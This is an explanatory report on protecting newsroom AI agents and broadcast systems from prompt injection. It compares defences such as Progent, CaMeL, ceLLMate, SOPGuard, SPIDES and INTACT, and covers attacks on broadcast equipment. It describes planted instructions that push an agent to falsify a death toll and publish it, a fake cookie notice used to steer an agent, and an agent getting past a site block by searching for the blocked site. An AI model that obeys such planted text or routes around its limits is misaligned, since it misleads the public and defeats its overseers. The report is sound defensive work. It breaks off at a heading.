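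In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. A language model writes this list from the user's request and can extend it as results arrive. The attack targeted that model by describing the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised. The test is only indirect evidence about CaMeL or the flood form, because Progent's agent still reads untrusted text itself.

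The agent and the list-writing model used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Narisetty and colleagues took eight tasks from each of three areas of the AgentDojo benchmark, paired each task with every planted attack for its area, and repeated the whole test three times. The table gives the average attack success rates.

| Area | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
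| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did worse overall than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues wrote the adaptive attack by hand, without using automated search to improve it, and they suspect that making the planted text sound routine also made the agent less likely to follow it. The low figure may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The zeros for office work can't be used to judge Progent, because the small model ignored those attacks even without it.

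Under the standard attack, Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent and required about fifteen times as many model calls per task.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a broader study from the same month, gives better evidence. It tested ten defences with five models. One model rewrote attacks aimed at another, learning only how often each version succeeded. On AgentDojo, the adapted attacks succeeded at most 1.8 per cent of the time against CaMeL and 7.7 per cent against Progent. Against a filter called PIGuard, the standard attack never succeeded on one of the models, but the adapted attacks succeeded 28 per cent of the time. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the adapted attacks succeeded up to 12.7 per cent of the time against Progent.

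Like SEAgent's rules, CaMeL's labels don't depend on how a page is worded. The attacker had only six rounds of rewriting, though, so a more persistent one might do better.

CaMeL's security again reduced the number of tasks it completed. With no attack present, it completed between 26.3 and 52.6 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 63.2 to 89.5 per cent for agents with no defence. In a separate test in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL let through 2.5 per cent of attacks and completed 27.5 per cent of tasks, while one filter let through 7.5 per cent of attacks and completed 90 per cent of tasks. A newsroom might reasonably prefer the filter for an agent that can do no harm. For a fixed job such as the flood form, the newsroom doesn't have to choose between security and completed tasks, because the plan never needs to change.

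### False claims in valid forms

Suppose someone copies the council's flood page to a lookalike site and changes 12 deaths to 40. The monitoring agent opens the copy and fills in the form accurately, with the address it opened, a plausible time, the type "casualty figure" and a summary that reports 40 deaths. The form passes every check, so a false death toll enters the staging area even though nobody has taken over the agent or any other system.

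None of the designs in this section prevents this. *Trident* lists it as a limitation, since a false answer in the required format still reaches the planner. Narisetty and colleagues similarly note that checks on actions don't cover misleading summaries.

Planted text can also make an agent misreport a genuine page. The validator can catch some of these cases if the form has a fifth field for the exact sentence that supports the claim. It would check that the sentence appears in the page's visible text and that any number in the summary appears in the sentence. An agent could then no longer turn 12 deaths into 40 unless the page mentioned 40. But a reader's comment below the council's statement might mention 40, and the lookalike site would still pass the check.

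A fixed-choice field can also contain false information. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated an attack they call branch steering, in which false information sends an agent down a path its own plan allows. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and landed on the attacker's site.

The danger of a false claim type depends on what it triggers, so the newsroom should decide what each type does on the assumption that it will sometimes be false. If the staging service sent every "evacuation order" straight to the alert system, one wrong choice from a list of six types could send a false alert to a million phones. If the service moved the report to the top of the editor's queue instead, a false report would take a minute of the editor's attention.

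To guard against the lookalike site, the newsroom could keep a list of official addresses, and the validator would mark an item as coming from a known source only if its address were on the list. The list doesn't help when the known source is wrong or hacked, as happened with the USGS earthquake alerts and the Polish Press Agency's dispatches. A second source helps in those cases, provided it didn't copy the first. The editor who reviews the staged item also needs to see the original page and who runs it, because the form looks the same whether the figure came from the council or an impostor.

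## Checking each action an agent takes on a website

A form and a staging area suit a job that never changes. But an editor may want an agent to work inside the CMS, for example to add captions or repair links across forty stories. That agent has to click buttons on the CMS's pages, so the newsroom needs software that can stop it from clicking the wrong one.

The model returns an action such as "click element 12" or "click at this point on the screen", but the effect of that action depends on the page. The same click can save a draft on one page and change a live story on another, and the two buttons may have the same name. A rule about clicks alone therefore can't specifically forbid publishing.

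Rules about where an agent may go have a similar problem. In an early experiment described in *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) stopped an agent from opening the discussion site Hacker News directly, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. Researchers have since tried attaching rules to the request a click sends, to the site that data comes from, and to individual parts of a page.

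### Checking the request

A website's records normally change only when a browser sends a request to the site's server. The site's developers know what each request does, but outsiders can't be sure, so Meng and colleagues' system, ceLLMate, relies on the developers to publish an "agent sitemap" that pairs each kind of request with the action it performs. In their example for Amazon, a GET request for the basket page is `ViewCart`, and a POST request to the final checkout address is `PlaceOrder`.

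Developers or administrators then write policies that allow an action, deny it or allow it only under a condition, such as a purchase price below a certain amount. If an editor asks an agent to save a draft in the CMS, ceLLMate works as follows.

1. A language model reads the editor's request and lists the websites the task needs. It sees no web pages, so planted text can't influence the list.
2. For each site, the model picks the smallest set of ready-made policies that covers the task.
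3. The editor sees those policies in a dialog box and confirms them. They then stay fixed until the editor changes them.
4. A browser extension intercepts every request from the agent's session, looks it up and either lets it through or blocks it.

This would stop the attack in which a reader's tip page directs an agent to the CMS. The producer asked only for a summary of the page, so the CMS wouldn't be on the list, and ceLLMate would block requests to it however the agent got there.

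Telling a draft from a live story takes more care. In WordPress, the requests to save a draft and to publish it can have the same address and method and differ only in a status field, so the sitemap would have to cover the contents of a request as well as its address. An update to a story that is already live may contain only the new text, so the policy would also need to check whether the story is live. ceLLMate can take such a value from the page, as it does with the total in an Amazon basket.

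Meng and colleagues tested how well three models from 2025 chose policies for 209 shopping, travel and software tasks. Each model chose exactly the right set in at least 94 per cent of the tasks in every category. Filling in settings, such as a price limit, was harder. On 32 shopping tasks that needed them, the models got both the policies and the settings right 81 to 97 per cent of the time. One model confused a wish list with a shopping basket. A model could just as easily misread "update the flood story" when the CMS holds both a live version and a draft, and the editor would have to notice the mistake in the dialog box.

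Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate's blocking with WASP, a collection of prompt injection attacks on browser agents. Current models resist most of these attacks, so they replaced the agent with scripts that carried out the attackers' goals directly, as a fully hijacked agent would. The user had asked only for a comment or an upvote on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The twelve scripts tried to delete projects, steal access tokens and add the attacker as a collaborator, among other things, and ceLLMate blocked all of them. The test was small, but its result doesn't depend on how well any model resists prompt injection.

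ceLLMate added a small delay, far shorter than the time most agents spend waiting for the model. Eleven page visits took 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate. With it, they took 7.25 per cent longer when the sitemap had 100 entries and 15 per cent longer when it had 300.

WASP also has attacks on the forum site Reddit, which Meng and colleagues left out. The attacker's goal there is usually to post a harmful comment, and the user has already given the agent permission to comment. ceLLMate checks only whether a policy permits a request and doesn't track what influenced it. If an editor asks an agent to update the live flood story from a web page, the policy has to permit the edit, so a planted figure of 40 deaths goes through like a genuine one.

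Requests missing from the sitemap have no more protection than they do today. ceLLMate also doesn't check WebSockets, which are open connections that many sites use for live updates. A CMS that lets two people edit a story at once may send its edits that way. The prototype assumes that no other browser extension interferes with it, an assumption the BragJack attack showed to be risky.

### Checking the origin

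Browsers separate websites by origin, the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. `http://www.example.com` and `https://www.example.com` are different origins because their schemes differ. The same-origin policy enforces these boundaries on scripts but not on agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven AI browsers in early 2026 and report in their University of Washington paper, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, that in several the policy was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

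*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SOPGuard, a system that extends the same-origin policy to agents. SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with its origin and carries those labels over to anything the agent writes using that material. Before the agent types or posts something, SOPGuard compares the labels with the origin of the receiving page. If they differ, it stops and asks the user.

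Wang and colleagues had agents handle private data on one site, such as an inbox or an insurance account, and then visit a page on another site where an attacker had planted text. ChatGPT Atlas wrote the exact data the attacker wanted into the second page in 99 of 150 runs, and Perplexity's Comet, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 92 of 150. Adding SOPGuard to BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, reduced the rate to zero and made tasks take 2 to 6 per cent longer.

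Some leaks happened without an attacker. When a page displayed part of another site in a frame, and the user asked BrowserOS to write a summary of the page in a text box on that page, BrowserOS copied the framed site's private data into the box every time.

SOPGuard would catch an agent typing a figure from a tip page into the CMS, because the two have different origins. It would also interrupt an agent entering the correct figure from the council's site. Much of a newsroom's work is moving outside information into its own systems, so editors would see the question constantly and probably tire of reading it.

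SOPGuard can miss attacks in which the planted text and the target are on the same site. A reader's comment stored in the CMS has the same origin as the live story, so SOPGuard wouldn't stop the change if the comment led an agent to change the story. SOPGuard also has no labels to compare when an agent presses "Delete", because that action copies no data.

Google has a related design for the agent built into Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of sites for each task. The agent may read sites on one list but may click and type only on sites on the other. A separate gating function, which is never exposed to untrusted web content, decides which sites go on each list. If a tip page were on the reading list and the CMS were on neither, the agent couldn't read the CMS or click and type in it.

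Google's first release was simpler and tracked only the sites where the agent could act. In August, Berschadski (2026) again wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits the agent to sites relevant to the task, but didn't mention a separate reading list. In the source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, a check on moves between origins is on by default and a setting to confirm each new origin is off. Google can change such settings remotely, so the code is weak evidence of which settings any given user has. A newsroom shouldn't plan around the full two-list design until Google says it is in use.

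Even the full design would do more to prevent leaks than false edits. If an editor asks the agent to copy a figure from a web page into the CMS, the agent must be able to read the page and write to the CMS, so text on the page can influence the edit. Chrome also has a second model, which sees a description of each proposed action but not the web page, and can veto actions that don't fit the user's goal. Chrome tries to pause before consequential steps as well. Google gives payments, messages and contracts as examples, but Chrome probably won't recognise every CMS's "Update" button as consequential.

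Administrators have a less precise but more dependable control. According to Google's help page *Gemini in Chrome*, they can list addresses where auto browse, Chrome's agent, may not act. Unlike Chrome's general blocklist, this list should still let staff open the CMS. The list is worth setting up now because Google has made auto browse available to eligible business users in the United States.

### Hiding the untrusted parts of a page

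Origin checks treat a whole site as a single source, but a CMS page can contain an editor's draft beside a stranger's comment. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues separate the two within the page. The site's owner labels the regions that outsiders can write in, and software replaces each region with a placeholder such as "user comment" before the agent sees the page.

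If the agent needs something from a hidden region, it asks a quarantined model, which can answer only with a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. In tests on ten purpose-built sites, agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. No attack from a strengthened version of WASP succeeded.

An attacker can still influence the quarantined model's answers. Suppose an agent has to find the reader comment that reports a factual error and open the story it refers to. Text in one comment could make the model answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and the agent would open and edit the wrong story. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest extra rules on actions to close it.

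### How SPIDES works on a CMS page

Information-flow control labels data by how much it can be trusted and who may see it, and blocks actions that would mix the labels in forbidden ways. CaMeL does this for the values in a plan written in advance. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does it for the parts of a web page, so the agent can look at each page before choosing its next step.

The user first lists the sites whose owners they trust. Those owners give each part of their pages two labels. The integrity label is Trusted if the owner vouches for the content, and Untrusted if, for example, a reader wrote it. The reader label lists who may receive the content, which can be the user alone, the user and certain sites, or everyone (Public). SPIDES treats all content on other sites as Untrusted and Public, and ignores any labels their owners add.

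Suppose an editor has opened an unpublished follow-up to the flood story in the CMS. The page also shows a reader's comment on the earlier story, and the CMS's developers have labelled it like this:

| Part of the page | Integrity | Readers | What the agent sees at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Trusted | The user and the CMS | `[var_1]` |
| Reader's comment | Untrusted | Public | `[var_2]` |
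| Publish button | Trusted | Public | The button and its name |

SPIDES also keeps a label for the agent's context, meaning everything the model has read during the task. The context starts as Trusted and Public. SPIDES hides any part of a page that would make this label stricter. If *I* and *R* are the integrity and readers of a part of the page, and *I*ctx and *R*ctx are those of the context, SPIDES hides the part when

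*I*ctx = Trusted and *I* = Untrusted, or *R*ctx ⊄ *R*.

The first condition hides the comment because the context is still Trusted. The second hides the draft because the context is open to everyone and the draft isn't. The model receives the names of the variables that store these texts instead of the texts themselves.

The agent has two ways to use hidden text. It can send a variable to a quarantined model, as in the dual-model pattern, and SPIDES stores the answer in a new variable. The agent can pass that answer to the user without reading it, which is enough if the editor wants a summary of the comments. Otherwise, the agent can reveal the text to itself, and the context then takes on the stricter label, which never loosens during the task. Revealing the comment makes the context Untrusted, and revealing the draft limits the context's readers to the user and the CMS.

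Before each action, SPIDES checks the labels of the context and of any variable the action uses.

| Action | When SPIDES allows it without approval |
|---|---|
| Looking at a page | Always |
| Clicking, navigating or submitting on a trusted site | If the context and the input are Trusted |
| Clicking, navigating or submitting on any other site | If the context and the input are Trusted, or the site is a permitted reader of the data |
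| Typing or selecting without submitting, on any site | If the context and the input are Trusted, or the site is a permitted reader of the data |
| Running code in the page | Never |

If a click or typed input fails its test, SPIDES asks the user to approve it. Clicks on trusted sites get the strict rule because the user may be logged in there, and any click might then use the account's permissions.

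Suppose the comment contains an instruction for agents to change 12 deaths to 40 and publish. If the editor asks the agent only to publish the draft, the agent never needs to read the comment, and it presses Publish without further approval. If the editor asks it to fix any mistake that readers have pointed out, the agent probably has to reveal the comment, and it may then follow the planted instruction. SPIDES lets it type 40 into the draft, since the CMS is a permitted reader. But revealing the comment has made the context Untrusted, so SPIDES stops the agent from pressing Publish and asks the editor.

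Every later click in the CMS during that task needs approval too. The same applies after the agent reads any outside website, because all text from such sites is Untrusted. A newsroom using SPIDES would therefore do best to keep web research and CMS editing in separate tasks, each with a fresh context.

The reader label protects unpublished work. If the agent has revealed both the draft and the comment, it can't type anything into an outside site without approval, because that site isn't a permitted reader of the draft.

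These rules guard against attackers but don't catch an agent's own mistakes. For example, an agent might wrongly change the accurate death toll in Monday's story to match Wednesday's. SPIDES would let it press Update because it has read only the newsroom's own Trusted stories. For the same reason, an agent with a Trusted context may send confidential text to any site. Zverev and colleagues allow this deliberately, since no attacker has influenced the decision, but an agent could still expose a source by pasting their name into the wrong form.

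### The test against other defences

Zverev and colleagues built a closed set of 28 linked websites, including a shop, a social network and a search engine, and labelled the 16 on the user's trusted list. They wrote 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required moving information between sites, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks were designed to cause an unauthorised action and half to cause a leak.

In the 50 attacks that used planted instructions, the test software simulated the worst case by replacing the main model's choice with the attacker's intended actions whenever the instruction reached that model. The other six attacks planted false data that a task depended on, and the software left the models' responses unchanged. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among five models, three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5) and two from OpenAI (the Sol and Terra versions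 of GPT-5.6).

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% |
| Untrusted Content Masking | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

SOPGuard's result looks worse than it is because SOPGuard was designed to stop data from moving between sites, and many of these attacks stayed within one site or aimed at an action instead of a leak. In the clearest example, a private message told the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile on the same social network. With SOPGuard, the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address but stopped it from pressing "Save changes".

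Masking blocked every planted instruction. It failed only against the six attacks that used false data, which succeeded between 43 and 63 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Nikolić and colleagues had described this weakness, but six attacks are too few to measure it precisely.

SPIDES completed fewer tasks than an unprotected agent with three of the five models and slightly more with Claude Opus 5. With Opus 5.5, it completed 67.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 58.2 per cent for the unprotected agent. Anthropic's safety filters blocked some of the unprotected agent's replies when it read files containing passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid those files from the main model.

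The protection roughly doubled the cost, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task. It also took more of the user's time, requiring 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

### What the zero depends on

The zero result follows from the rules, so testing more attacks of the same kind would add little. A newsroom should instead examine the conditions the rules depend on, because several of them are doubtful in a CMS.

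Zverev and colleagues assumed a user who approves every harmless request and refuses every one that an attacker influenced, which no editor manages all day. When a hidden attack directs the agent to press Publish, SPIDES stops it and asks the editor whether to allow the action. The attack still succeeds if the editor clicks "approve" out of habit.

The standard rules also don't treat typing as a consequential action, on the assumption that it changes nothing until somebody submits it. Many editing tools, however, save automatically. This does little harm in a CMS that keeps those saves in a private draft. But if a graphics tool sends each new word to the screen as someone types it, an agent with an Untrusted context could change a caption without pressing a button. A newsroom would have to treat typing as a consequential action in such a tool.

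SPIDES works on a text description of each page, so the results don't apply to agents that work from screenshots. The test also left out attacks on the browser or the website itself, such as exploiting a flaw to run an attacker's code in the page and rewrite the labels.

Reader labels name whole sites, so they can't distinguish between people or pages within a site. A label can list the CMS as a permitted reader of a reporter's notes on a source, but it can't allow the notes in the reporter's file while barring them from a public story on the same origin. Only the check on the final click can then prevent the agent from publishing the notes.

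The default label is the weakest point for most newsrooms. An unlabelled part of a page takes the label of the nearest labelled element around it. If no surrounding element has a label and the site is on the trusted list, SPIDES treats the part as Trusted and Public.

Suppose the CMS developers forget to label the comment box. The agent then sees the reader's comment in full, and the context stays Trusted. If the comment leads the agent to change the death toll and press Publish, SPIDES is still running, but it finds nothing Untrusted and allows both actions without asking.

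Leaving the CMS off the trusted list doesn't help, because SPIDES would then treat the drafts as Public and the user as having no account on the CMS. The CMS would count as a permitted reader of everything on its own pages, so an agent under an attacker's influence could press Publish without approval.

A developer can reverse the default by marking the outermost element of every CMS page as Untrusted and readable only by the user and the CMS. The rest of the page inherits those labels, and the developer then marks the headings, menus and buttons as Trusted and Public one by one. Anything the developer forgets to mark, such as a comment box, stays hidden from the agent. If a button is missed, the agent can't read its name and someone will report the problem.

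### Who would write the labels

If the newsroom built its own CMS, its developers can do the labelling. They know which parts of the code print readers' comments, and one label there covers every comment on the site. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to mark all the untrusted regions of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand. Reader labels take more thought, because an editor has to decide which notes, drafts and contact details may go where. Someone also has to check the labels after each redesign.

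Most newsrooms buy their CMS and usually can't edit the supplier's pages. A newsroom could put a proxy between the browser and the CMS to add labels as pages pass through, as Nikolić and colleagues did with GitLab. But if a supplier update renames part of a page, the proxy's rule may no longer match. The label then disappears, and under the usual default the comments become Trusted again with no error message.

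A model can also guess the labels. Nikolić and colleagues removed all the text from pages, so that planted text could not influence the result, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 find the untrusted regions from the remaining structure. It missed none of the groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, about 7 per cent on Booking.com and about 10 per cent on GitLab. This is accurate enough for a first draft that a developer will check, but not for a defence that can fail because of one omission. Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that, in one test of masking, a single mislabelled element raised the attack success rate from zero to 6 per cent.

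Iqbal doubts that owners can label everything even if they try, because advertisements, widgets and other outside scripts add material to a page after it loads. On 1,270 real web pages, the browser's own records wrongly listed 58.7 per cent of these third-party elements as the site's own. The editing screens of a CMS probably have fewer outside scripts than a public page, but plugins and previews of social media posts can add them.

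Iqbal's alternative, INTACT, needs no labels from the owner. It records which script created or changed each element, and it shows the model one element at a time, so text in one element can't direct a click on another. The agent can do only what an element normally allows, so it can't click a plain paragraph. It also needs the user's consent to act on third-party elements. In tests on 1,091 pages, 12.8 per cent of attacks got past INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1 per cent for an ordinary planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planning stage got no further than a request for consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7 per cent of tasks.

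INTACT would treat a reader's comment as the site's own content if the CMS's server delivered it. The comment still couldn't make the agent press Publish, because the model would decide about the button without the comment in its input. But INTACT has the same problem with consent as the other systems, and it covers attacks on one page at a time, whereas a newsroom agent may read a claim on one site and type it into another.

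A newsroom buying a CMS could ask the supplier to label text written by outsiders and to publish a list of the requests that change live content. Only the supplier can keep both up to date, and one set of labels would serve all its customers. If the supplier won't, the newsroom can still block the agent from the editing pages or give it an account that can only save drafts, neither of which depends on labels.

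## Separating broadcast control systems from agents

A newsroom can stop an agent from publishing in a CMS by limiting the agent's account. But some broadcast equipment has no accounts and accepts commands from machines on its network that identify themselves correctly, so the newsroom has to protect it mainly by controlling which machines can reach it.

Much of this equipment is also old, because broadcasters keep it for many years, and a channel that runs round the clock leaves few chances to restart a server for a security update. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of mainly public broadcasters, publishes security requirements for suppliers as R 143. Version 2.4, *Cybersecurity Recommendation for media vendors' systems, software & services* (2024), warns that connected media devices still tend to be as poorly secured as they were before anyone connected them. EBU expert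 groups found significant vulnerabilities in a third of the media systems they studied, according to IBC, which runs a broadcast trade show.

### How a running order reaches playout

Newsroom computer systems commonly use the Media Object Server (MOS) protocol to send running orders to the machines that play clips, show graphics and run the prompter. More than 150 companies were helping to develop the protocol by 2021, according to MOS Group's *MOS FAQ*.

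Suppose a producer adds the flood story, with a clip, a caption and a still photograph, to the six o'clock running order. Under MOS Group's *Media Object Server (MOS) Protocol v2.8.5* (2017), the systems handle this change as follows.

1. The story contains references to the clip, caption and photograph, which stay on the machines that store them.
2. The newsroom system collects the references and builds a playlist on each machine, listing only the items stored there. This story therefore adds to three playlists. The newsroom system can also send the full script to the prompter.
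3. Each machine acknowledges the message, which means it has understood the message and saved whatever it needs to. It typically doesn't check at this point that the footage exists.
4. If the producer later moves or deletes an item, the newsroom system sends only that change, and the machines apply changes in the order they arrive.
5. An operator or the playout automation plays the items. The protocol also has direct commands to play, pause and stop.

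Anyone who can edit a connected running order can therefore change the playlists without a further step. One protocol message marks a running order as editorially approved or not approved, but it has no direct effect on the other messages. Suppliers and stations decide what it does, so a station shouldn't assume that unapproved changes stay off the playout machines. An optional part of the protocol also lets a media machine request changes to the running order, so an agent that controls a graphics machine might be able to alter the programme.

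Version 2.8.5 identifies machines by names and network addresses that engineers enter in advance. Each message includes the names of the two systems, but the standard format has no field for a password. A program on the same network could probably pass as the newsroom system by copying its name, and perhaps its address.

The protocol's developers have since added better protection. MOS Group's *Media Object Server (MOS) Protocol v4.0* (2019) supports encrypted connections and strongly recommends a username and password. It still allows unencrypted links inside a station's local network and calls for newsroom systems to keep supporting earlier versions. One product from the graphics supplier Vizrt works with versions 2.6 to 4.0 (*MOS Profile Support*) but offers encryption only from 4.0 (*Secure Communication*). A station that buys "MOS 4.0" equipment may therefore still run unprotected links.

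Even a properly secured link proves only that a message came from the newsroom system. If a misled agent edits the running order there, the playout machine receives the change from a trusted sender. Encryption keeps out unknown machines, but the station also has to limit what agents can do in the newsroom system.

### The sabotage of TV5Monde

On 8 April 2015 an attack took the French international broadcaster TV5Monde off the air. *Lessons from TV5Monde 2015 Hack* (Suiche, 2017) summarises a talk by investigators from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency.

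The attackers first got in on 23 January, through a server that journalists used to send in material. The server was open to the internet and still had its default password, but it wasn't connected to the internal network, so they soon abandoned it. They returned on 6 February, using another company's account for TV5Monde's virtual private network (VPN), which gives outside users an encrypted connection to the internal network. There they found two Windows computers that managed cameras, and used one to create an administrator account for the whole Windows network. They then spent more than five weeks collecting passwords, partly from the internal wiki, and checking which ones still worked.

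The sabotage began at 19:57, when the attackers changed the network settings of the encoders, which prepare the channels for transmission. The changes would take effect only when staff restarted the machines. At 20:58 the attackers altered the website and social media accounts. At 21:48 they erased the software on switches and routers, and screens went black.

BBC's *How France's TV5 was almost destroyed by 'Russian hackers'* instead reports that the director-general, Yves Bigot, heard at 20:40 that all 12 channels were down. The investigators' time is probably more accurate because it comes from equipment logs, and DW's *French TV channel hit by hackers claiming 'IS' ties* (2015) also puts the outage at about ten o'clock. An engineer found the machine the attackers were using and unplugged it from the internet. The first channel returned at 05:25, about seven and a half hours after the screens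 went black, and others followed that morning. Computer Weekly's *Cyber attack aimed at destruction, says TV5Monde* puts the total time off air at ten hours.

Recovery took much longer. Staff went back to fax machines, and TV5Monde stayed disconnected from the internet for months. The attack cost €5 million in the first year and more than €3 million each year after that for new protection. The messages posted that night claimed to come from Islamic State, but France blamed Russian military intelligence in its Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025).

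The attack involved no AI agent, but it is good evidence for separating networks. The attackers could go no further from the isolated server, even though it had a default password, but they eventually used one outside company's account to reach the equipment that kept twelve channels on air. ANSSI's remedies included a separate network for administrators, dedicated machines for outside companies, and a ban on browsing the web from privileged accounts. A newsroom can apply the same ban to agents by never running an agent that reads the web under an account that manages broadcast equipment.

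### Radio stations hijacked through their backups

Ten years later, attackers needed much less preparation to get on air. Media Confidential (2025) reported that in November 2025 they hijacked two American radio stations within three days, playing fake emergency tones and a song with racist lyrics. One, a Houston sports station, lost its commentary on a live American football game, according to Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack* (2025).

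The attackers had apparently reached Barix devices, which carry a programme from the studio to the transmitter, and set them to receive other audio. The targeted devices were directly open to the internet and had short passwords, according to SBE Chapter 36's *FCC Urges Broadcasters to Follow Cybersecurity Best Practices* (2025), a notice from a local group of broadcast engineers.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, responded with a public warning. Michigan Association of Broadcasters' *FCC Urges Broadcasters to Follow Cybersecurity Best Practices* (2025) sets out its advice:

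- Install security updates as soon as manufacturers release them.
- Replace default passwords with strong ones and change them regularly.
- Where feasible, put the equipment behind a firewall and allow remote management only from authorised devices, through a VPN.
- Monitor emergency alert equipment and review its logs for unauthorised access.
- Review a list of best practices that an FCC advisory council issued in 2014.

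None of this advice was new. After similar hijackings in 2016, Barix said its devices were secure when set up correctly, as The Sunday Guardian noted. In June 2026 the FCC adopted rules requiring updates, strong passwords or equivalent checks, and a firewall or similar network separation. The rules cover alert equipment, studio-to-transmitter links and remotely managed devices that feed programmes, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *FCC Adopts New Rules to Modernize Emergency Alert System* (2026). Stations have 60 days to comply once the order appears in the Federal Register.

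Both stations were running on backup systems when the attackers struck. The Houston station had moved to its backup transmitter site, and the other station, in Virginia, had switched automatically to a backup audio source after detecting silence. Backup equipment needs the same protection as the main system, because engineers may not look at it for months and its output goes straight to air when something fails.

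### The agents that IBC's project put in a control room

Some broadcasters are experimenting with agents that operate this kind of equipment. ITN, the BBC and Channel 4 led a 2025 project in which suppliers and broadcasters built a team of agents for live production. The table is based on the project's presentation, IBC's *AI Agent Assistants for Live Production* (2025).

| Agent | What it could change |
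|---|---|
| Orchestrator (Google) | Nothing itself, but it gave tasks to the other agents |
| Rundown (Cuez) | The running order, including adding items and setting them aside |
| Automator (Cuez) | Vision mixers, graphics and playout devices, by sending them commands |
| Automation (BBC) | Camera cuts and clips during a live broadcast |
| Music automation | Shots during a live performance |
| Graphics (BBC, NBCUniversal and HighfieldAI) | Captions and other graphics |
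| Checking (ITN) | Errors in the running order, through other agents |
| Audio (Shure) | Microphone direction, sound settings and noise reduction |
| Video enhancer (EVS) | The framing, blurring and speed of clips |
| Content discovery (Moments Lab) | Nothing; it searched the archive |
| Transmission (Monks) | Nothing; it answered questions about the output |

One sample command told the rundown agent to build a running order from a web page. Another told the automator agent to jump to a story and trigger its caption. Together, these commands could put content from the open web on screen, and the presentation mentions no approval step. The orchestrator could also plan ahead and "reroute" around failures, which is useful when a server crashes but risky when the failure is a deliberate refusal.

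The team hadn't settled how agents should prove what they were allowed to do. It wrote "Authorisation (how?)" on the project's timeline and described security and authentication as "not on point" in its list of lessons. Missing security is forgivable in a part-time experiment built across three hackathons and shown at a trade fair. But the experiment also showed that agents from rival suppliers can work together on production equipment with little instruction, and a station could be tempted to connect them before anyone works out how to authorise them.

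IBC's 2026 project on agents came from different broadcasters, Astro in Malaysia and ITV in Britain. It aimed to connect more of the process, from live production to highlights, translation and personalised clips, and to let agents make more decisions. In an IBC preview, the project's leaders said that people would choose between highlights and validate finished translations. They described who would approve the output, but not how a machine would check that an agent was allowed to send it a command.

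### Four network zones

A station can answer part of that question by deciding where on its network an agent may run. Most stations can think of their network as four zones, each accepting only a few listed connections from the one before.

1. **Internet.** The web-facing agent runs here, in a remote browser or on its own machine. It can open public sites and send completed forms, such as the flood report, to a staging service. It has no other route inward.
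2. **Office.** This zone has email, reporters' computers, the staging area and any agents that work on internal text. Agents here can't browse the web or connect to production machines. They send requests for changes to a command broker on the border with the production zone.
3. **Production.** This zone has the newsroom computer system, the archive, the editing suites and the graphics templates. Reporters reach the newsroom system through its normal login, and the broker has a limited account there.
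4. **Playout.** This zone has the playout automation, on-air graphics, encoders and links to the transmitter. It accepts running orders from the newsroom system and media from a few named servers. Nobody reads email or browses here, and no agent runs here.

Suppliers need access to make repairs, but that access can be dangerous, as the attack on TV5Monde through a supplier's account showed. EBU's R 143 says suppliers should first connect to a separate machine in a buffer zone between networks and log in with more than a password. The station should enable their accounts only while they are making repairs.

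Network zones leave a gap at the newsroom system, because reporters must write scripts there and playout must receive them. A firewall can't filter out bad scripts, but it can stop an office machine from posing as the newsroom system and sending MOS commands directly. The station can check this by adding the ports its MOS equipment uses to its sandbox test.

The industry's standards support this layout but don't deal with agents specifically. R 143 gives its highest priority to products that work on divided networks and use authenticated, encrypted connections, but its requirements for suppliers and equipment don't mention AI agents. Its companion, R 144, covers how media companies should organise security and makes broadcast systems the security chief's highest priority. NewscastStudio's *Navigating cybersecurity standards for media companies* (2026) reports that the EBU hasn't updated R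 144 since 2016 but released version 3.0 of R 143 in March 2025. The agents appeared at IBC six months after that release.

The World Broadcasting Unions publish a similar list, based on work by the EBU and its North American counterpart. According to Winslow's *World Broadcasting Unions Updates Cybersecurity Recommendations*, buyers can attach it to a tender. The latest update appears to be the one TVNewsCheck reported in April 2024 in *World Broadcasting Union Updates Cybersecurity Recommendations*. A station buying equipment now should also ask which functions the product opens to AI tools, whether those functions are off by default, and whether each agent gets its own account.

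### One-way transfer

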